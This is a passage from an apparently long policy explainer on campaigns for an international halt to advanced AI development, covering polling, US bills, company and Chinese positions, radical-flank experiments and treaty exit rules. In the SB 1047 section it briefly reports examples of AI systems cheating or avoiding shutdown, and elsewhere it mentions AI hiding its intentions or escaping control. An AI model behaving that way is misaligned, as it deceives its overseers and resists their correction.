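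Other polls are less encouraging for supporters of a halt. In Politico's poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Most people in the CBS survey wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety ahead of keeping the lead, but 69% also thought it important to compete with China. Many voters seem to want both safety and competition with China, and "careful" development, unlike a halt, lets them have both.

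Questions about falling behind also don't quite fit an international halt, because China would have to stop too, so they could make a treaty look less popular than it would be. But they leave out other losses, such as lower share prices, fewer jobs in the AI industry and later cures. A voter who likes the idea of a pause might turn against it after seeing their pension fund lose value. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which is easier to support because having a switch would cause much smaller losses than using it.

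How people vote is better evidence of how much they care. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in a November exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. This is a big change for an issue that was missing from Gallup's list of the country's most important problems. But people can vote against a local data centre because of electricity bills or noise without wanting to stop AI.

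### What Washington has done so far

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a law that Donald Trump opposed would need substantial Republican support. Those 67 Senate votes could also approve a formal treaty, but only if a president negotiated one.

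In September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A poll by the progressive group Data for Progress found that 68% of voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Congress hasn't passed the bill, and Casar's priorities for the new session now include a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

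The SAFE AI Act is a milder proposal but, so far, only a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) says it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These powers are roughly the domestic half of a managed slowdown. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time if AI automates its own research within a year or two.

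An American president has at least one way to stop an AI company at short notice without waiting for Congress. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. But making one company withdraw finished models for under three weeks is much easier than stopping every company from training new ones.

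Trump has otherwise preferred voluntary measures and encouraged the industry to police itself. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September he signed an accord with the heads of the leading AI companies that relied largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and outside auditors assess safety. He also sees AI as a driver of the stock market, a role that a halt would directly threaten.

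### What the companies would accept

The companies now talk more about limits, though none has proposed a halt. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. In November Amodei suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such delays are small compared with a halt, but they do slow development.

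OpenAI's November proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people needs a way to measure capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour.

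If Manheim is right, two parties that both want a limit can argue about the measure while they negotiate. But with a bad measure, capabilities could keep rising even if everyone complied. A halt that limits computing power avoids the need to measure capability directly, but capabilities could still rise as algorithms improve. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. MIRI's proposed limit is a hundredth of that figure, but better algorithms would weaken it too.

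### What Beijing has rejected

China's public response to talk of a slowdown has been hostile. In September its foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). But his essay had also called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. An analyst quoted in BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development* thought Beijing saw such calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage. China's rejection of a slowdown paired with continued chip restrictions doesn't show how it would answer an offer for both countries to stop on equal terms.

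China also says it wants cooperation. Its foreign ministry has called AI a common asset of humanity and urged countries to set up joint mechanisms instead of closed blocs, as UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development* reports. These statements commit Beijing to very little. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are trying to automate AI research. jacquesthibs describes the developer Zhipu's hope that its next model will be "fully self-training", and thinks Chinese companies take human-level AI more seriously than superintelligence. If the government thinks the same way, it probably doesn't see enough danger in racing for a halt to be stable.

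The US and China have begun with smaller steps. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In a new dialogue on superintelligence, the two governments are also meant to share ways of testing advanced models and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These measures resemble the first steps on MIRI's path towards a treaty, although neither government has said it wants one.

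Trump's position may be as great an obstacle as China's. In July the South China Morning Post quoted him as saying of the AI race, "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period". In November he said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology almost completely good but said people had to be careful with it. A government that really believed this would be close to Carlsmith's worst case, because it would see little reason to want a halt even if China obeyed it.

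Forecasts of a deal are mostly informal and put the chance low. Plan A's estimate of 5–20% is for a managed slowdown rather than a halt, and it comes from people who want the plan to succeed. The public also seems pessimistic. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly two-thirds of adults wanted an immediate pause, but most expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. The United States has not yet offered China a halt that would bind both countries, so estimates of how China would respond rest mainly on its statements about much less equal proposals.

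## What it costs to try and fail

A failed campaign for a halt would use up money and years, but that may be a reasonable gamble if the danger is as great as its supporters think. The objection is much stronger if failure would increase the danger. Demanding a halt might turn officials against easier measures they would otherwise have passed. Or governments might adopt only part of a halt, and that part might do more harm than good.

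### Whether a radical demand can backfire

Campaigners often hope that demanding a worldwide halt will shift the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics take seriously, and make an audit law look moderate. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued in 2024 that the window metaphor hides the risk of a backfire, because nobody accidentally closes a real window while trying to open it. A radical demand can make its supporters, their allies and their milder ideas all look unreasonable, since busy officials judge a proposal partly by whether the people behind it seem credible.

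Levin preferred a ratchet approach, in which campaigners win something small that is useful in itself and hard to reverse, so that their next request can be smaller. According to Levin, the farm lobby wins more than $10 billion a year in subsidies in roughly this way, by quietly making friends with everybody. Levin's AI example was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on their most advanced models. A later government could expand the office that collected the reports instead of creating one. But Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so small gains can also be easy to reverse.

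The evidence that radical proposals can backfire was mostly anecdotal. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Levin regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters" to show that those who fear AI are extreme or don't understand politics. The proposal also sometimes seemed to Levin to make a milder idea sound more reasonable. Levin knew of little systematic evidence for either effect and asked for more.

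Others with experience of Washington disagreed. One said that Congress now passes so few bills that the successful ones tend to be very large, such as Obamacare, so modest requests have no advantage. But they also said that many small proposals pass as additions to bills that Congress must pass, which somewhat supports Levin's case. Another had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none complained about radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why their idea couldn't move faster. This is encouraging for supporters of a halt, although officials may be too polite to tell visitors with radical ideas that they dislike them.

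Levin replied that a radical proposal needs a better explanation and is usually harder to carry out. Creating an agency to license AI training is a much bigger job than amending an export law. Levin objected only to demands for specific drastic action, not to public warnings such as those the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave after leaving Google. Levin accepted that if there were no time to build on small wins, even a 2% chance of passing an adequate policy would be the better choice, but with five years left, Levin would still have started small.

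### Whether keeping quiet misleads people

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who campaign for a stop to AI development, describe meeting many people who privately favour a halt but ask only for something milder. They call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They also think it is a bad strategy, and tell anyone who feels trapped by the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window". They say it let AI companies present a moratorium as an extreme position, and that people kept telling them most of the AI safety community disagreed with them.

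Several readers objected to the word "lying". Someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that has a better chance, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another reader suspected that many people at AI companies and safety organisations don't think AI progress should stop, in which case pressing them to confess would treat honest disagreement as lying.

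One reader offered a clearer example of misleading silence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about that. Another witness, Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. When they asked again, Altman said the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but he still didn't mention extinction.

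A campaigner can avoid misleading anyone without demanding a halt at every meeting. They could, for example, ask for an audit law and admit, if the subject comes up, that it wouldn't be enough. But that admission will hurt their campaign if officials react as Levin fears. The first people to speak take most of the risk, while everyone who shares their view benefits, so each has a reason to wait for the others. This is why Leahy and Alfour want large organisations and company staff to say publicly, and preferably together, that AI progress should stop. They accept that people will lose influence at first by being honest.

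### What California's vetoed bill shows

SB 1047 was a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares describes it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. Some of his friends helped draft the bill, and he had advised them to say much more explicitly that AI could cause human extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that Soares's advice had been wrong, because even the mild version was slightly too controversial.

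Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks proposals like SB 1047 invited politicians to treat AI as an ordinary young industry. As examples, he quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would set America behind China, and J.D. Vance saying that it would entrench the big technology companies. If SB 1047's supporters really expected everyone to die, he writes, asking for annual reports would "practically be fishy".

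Soares admits that he and his friend each found support for what they already believed. In discussion of the essay, a critic asked who would have opposed SB 1047, a mild bill, but backed a stronger one, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he allowed that hindsight might be making him remember his view as better than it was. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the bill's chances than about its purpose. California passed a narrower disclosure law the following year, which suggests that a milder bill could succeed but doesn't show whether a blunter SB 1047 would have improved the debate.

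The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is better evidence for speaking plainly. Soares and Yudkowsky sent it to about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement and one had no time. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements. Soares also recalls urging guests at a dinner to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest thing anyone said was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

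But praising a book is much easier than voting for a treaty. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and when Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had praised it privately would praise it publicly. His friend also pointed out that bluntness might have worked in 2025 without being wise in 2023, and thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares gave at least as much credit to examples of AI cheating or avoiding shutdown, and to the people who took them to Congress.

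Voters may respond differently from officials. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking about extinction may be a poor way to mobilise the public, and finds little strong evidence that famous people's warnings had increased interest in regulating AI. Many more people have since become worried, but dozens of local votes against data centres in 2026 suggest that voters still respond most to local problems.

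### Experiments on radical flanks

"Radical flank effect" is sociologists' term for how a movement's more extreme demands or methods raise or lower support for its moderate ones. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this effect with 2,772 people. Participants first read about a campaign group whose demands and tactics the researchers varied, then about a moderate group that was the same for everybody.

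In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical demand was to end all human use of animals for food, and the moderate one was for better farm conditions and less meat-eating. Radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks in animal blood, while moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins. In the second experiment, on climate, the radical group either demanded an end to all fossil fuel use within a year, or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars, or did both.

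| The first group's approach | Support for the moderate animal rights group | Support for the moderate climate group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics made people more supportive of the moderate group, which looked more reasonable by contrast. The effect was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment. Radical demands had no statistically clear effect on support for the moderate group, but they greatly reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, that group's support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, a bigger drop than radical tactics caused.

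A lawful campaign for a halt combines a radical demand with moderate tactics. In these experiments, that combination didn't clearly help or harm the moderates. The results therefore give little support to some campaigners' hope that demanding a halt will make an audit law look moderate, or to Levin's fear that it will make the law look mad.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their method may favour positive effects, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With more time in between, a bad impression of the first group might have spread to the second. No one tried to persuade participants that the two groups were really the same, as opponents of AI regulation probably would. The participants were also members of the public, whereas Levin was worried about officials.

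#### Climate protests outside the laboratory

In late 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers polled people just before and just after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), published by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate activism. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies also rose, but the researchers attributed this mostly to news coverage of the COP27 climate summit, held at the same time. The summit may also have helped Friends of the Earth.

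*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that protests such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure reduced people's support for the activists, their willingness to join the climate movement and their support for policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme protests caused larger drops. The study found no increase in support for a moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more studies, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. In these, extreme tactics could put people off the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

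Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, combined surveys with an analysis of news coverage. They found that Just Stop Oil had pushed politicians to address new oil and gas licences, and hadn't turned the public or policymakers against cutting emissions to net zero. Its effects on support for the climate movement and on state repression were less clear.

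In these studies, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them, but the findings differ on how they affected everyone else. The studies tested disruption, whereas most campaigners for an AI halt lobby, publish and march peacefully. The closest thing to radical tactics has come from individuals. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an attack inspired by fears about AI, which some members of the public celebrated and people in AI safety condemned. It would be wrong to hope for any benefit from such violence, and none of these studies measured how politicians vote after an attack.

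### When part of an ideal is worse than none

Even if demanding a halt does no harm and governments are persuaded to adopt part of it, the partial measures may not help. In their 1956 general theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster argued that when one condition of the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be an improvement.

A polluting monopoly is the usual example. Suppose buyers will pay 10 − *Q* for each tonne of a product when *Q* tonnes are on sale, and each tonne costs 2 to make and causes 5 in damage to the neighbours. The ideal output is 3 tonnes, which leaves society better off by 4.5. A monopolist would make 4 tonnes to keep the price high, leaving society better off by 4. Competing firms would make 8 tonnes and leave society worse off by 8. Competition is part of the ideal, but breaking up the monopoly without taxing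 pollution would be much worse than leaving it alone.

An ideal halt would include every country able to build superintelligence. It would cover chips and algorithms as well as training, last until development was safe, and end gradually. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in a 2023 debate, argued that campaigners should judge the version that governments would probably adopt. Belrose expected that version to leave out some countries and let chips keep improving. The theory shows that being closer to the ideal on paper doesn't make such a version safer, but it doesn't show that the version would be harmful.

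### A pause that leaves somebody out

If only some Western countries paused, Belrose expected their least careful researchers to work for foreign companies, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories could rent computers abroad, and other governments would use the pause to attract investment. Safety researchers in the pausing countries might have to wait for official approval before each experiment. As other countries caught up, pressure to lift the pause would grow whether or not anyone had made AI safer.

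Carlsmith similarly worries that restraint might cause democracies to lose ground to authoritarian states, and he thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this. The danger is that an authoritarian government with the best AI could keep its power permanently. Still, a modest American slowdown might not cause democracies to fall behind, if ChinaTalk is right about the size of the lead.

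Supporters reply that they aren't proposing to stop alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Scott Alexander imagines a supporter proposing a mutual, enforceable pause with China to an opponent who keeps answering that America can't stop while China races ahead. The supporter offers to discuss better objections, such as that China might refuse or cheat, but the opponent won't. Alexander quotes PauseAI, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher David Krueger, who all want an international agreement. He says anyone who attacks a unilateral pause should name somebody who wants one.

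That is a fair reply to critics who haven't listened, though he has himself criticised campaigners who mainly urge companies to stop on their own. It doesn't answer Belrose, who knew that advocates wanted an international pause but doubted they would get one. Campaigners don't control what a legislature does with their proposal, and Congress might find it much easier to restrict American companies than to reach an agreement with Beijing.

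Supporters can reduce this danger by making restraint conditional from the start. Krueger suggests that company leaders agree to pause if others do, that the United States and China then make the same conditional promise, and that other countries follow. A treaty's limits can also take effect only after certain countries have joined. That prevents a one-sided pause, but one refusal can block the whole agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 still hasn't taken effect because some of the 44 named countries that must ratify it haven't done so.

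### Limits that collapse or lift all at once

A treaty that includes everyone can still collapse. Suppose the United States enters with a seven-month lead, China catches up during the agreement, and the treaty breaks down after three years. The United States would then be in an even race, without the lead that a careful developer might have used for safety work. The world would have gained three years, and whether that was worth losing the lead would depend on how much researchers learned in that time.

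Belrose expected researchers to learn little during a pause. Researchers make AI safer by testing their ideas on real systems, and a pause would limit them to existing systems. Belrose thought alignment research had been poor before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and mostly worked on theory. The objection was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have limited them to models no more capable than GPT-4. Today's models are far more capable and have shown more of the behaviour that worries people, so a pause now would leave researchers more to study.

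The end of a pause could be dangerous too. Belrose assumed that chips would keep improving, because they have many other uses and are politically harder to restrict. If their performance for the price doubles every two and a half years, it will be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Developers could use all that improvement as soon as the limits ended. AI might then advance suddenly, without the intermediate models that would have shown people what was going wrong.

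Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares an AI treaty with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships that nobody had yet built to 35,000 tons. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. The limits ended two years later, and within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice that size.

Governments could instead raise an AI limit in steps. If the limit doubled every year after a ten-year pause, it would take almost seven years to catch up with the chips, because they would keep improving. Belrose accepted that an ideal pause would end this way but doubted that politicians would manage it.

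MIRI's draft treaty would reduce the risk of a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a pause ends by tracking chips and restricting research on better ones. A weaker treaty that dropped those parts to win votes would be easier to pass but more dangerous to end. Even then, AI would be no more capable at the end of a ten-year pause than it would have been without the pause. The danger comes from reaching that level suddenly, and it has to be weighed against whatever people learned during the pause.

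### A halt that never ends

A halt could also do harm by lasting too long. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who compared four scenarios for MIRI) argued in 2023 that a temporary pause might become permanent. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. Barnett gave a 10–50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thought a pause that ended only when developers proved their AI safe might last decades, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions.

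He thought a long pause would need something like a global police state. Countries that broke it might become extremely rich, and the world can't stop even tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards. The cost of training would also keep falling. If an international ban made chips about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade. He wrote that, by one estimate of how much computation the human brain does, it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. MIRI's draft sets its limit at the same number of operations. If he is right, the limit would eventually allow the kind of AI it is meant to prevent, unless governments lowered it or kept algorithms from improving.

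Preventing algorithmic progress is the part of restraint most likely to require intrusive surveillance. Carlsmith finds the monitoring needed to rule out secret research much more frightening than the monitoring of chips. His main worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI systems without controlling them, just as America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them. Rival countries have no neutral body that they would both trust with their secrets. Governments might therefore merge development into a single project, or let one country use military dominance to enforce the rules.

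However, unrestricted AI development could also concentrate power in a company or government that got far ahead. Carlsmith thinks restraint might reduce that danger by giving people time to prepare, and he suggests dividing oversight between several independent bodies. A halt of only a few years, based mainly on controlling chips, would also avoid much of the surveillance that Matthew Barnett fears. Barnett said he would accept even a police state if a global AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence showed that. His objection depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is.

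### Planning the way out

Governments can reduce some of these harms by deciding in advance how an agreement will end. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, and found that none says what would count as having achieved its purpose. They mainly say how a country can leave early. He compares several rules for relaxing a limit on training, grading each by his own judgement:

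| Rule for relaxing or leaving the limit | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Has worked before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
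| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Ending the limits once safety research has progressed enough would track the danger best, but this rule is harder to verify and has hardly any precedent. Experts might disagree about whether the research had progressed enough, and companies with money at stake would pressure them. A fixed end date avoids that argument, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A rule based on incidents would tempt anyone who wanted to keep the limits to cause an incident.

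Finke recommends a mixture in which the agreement would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Once they agreed, they would raise the limit gradually.

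This would make a sudden jump less likely if negotiations went well, and the five-year term answers part of Matthew Barnett's worry. But if the members couldn't agree even on an extension, the limits would end while some of them still thought AI was too dangerous. Keeping the limits until everyone agreed to raise them would prevent that, but it would also let any one country block progress indefinitely, which might put governments off signing.

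Members could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest that anyone has built a leading data centre is about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider got ahead. If no such outsider existed, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, which gives the other members more warning but binds a worried government for longer. A notice period can also give diplomats time to persuade a government to stay. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then reversed its decision before the notice ran out. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and did not return.
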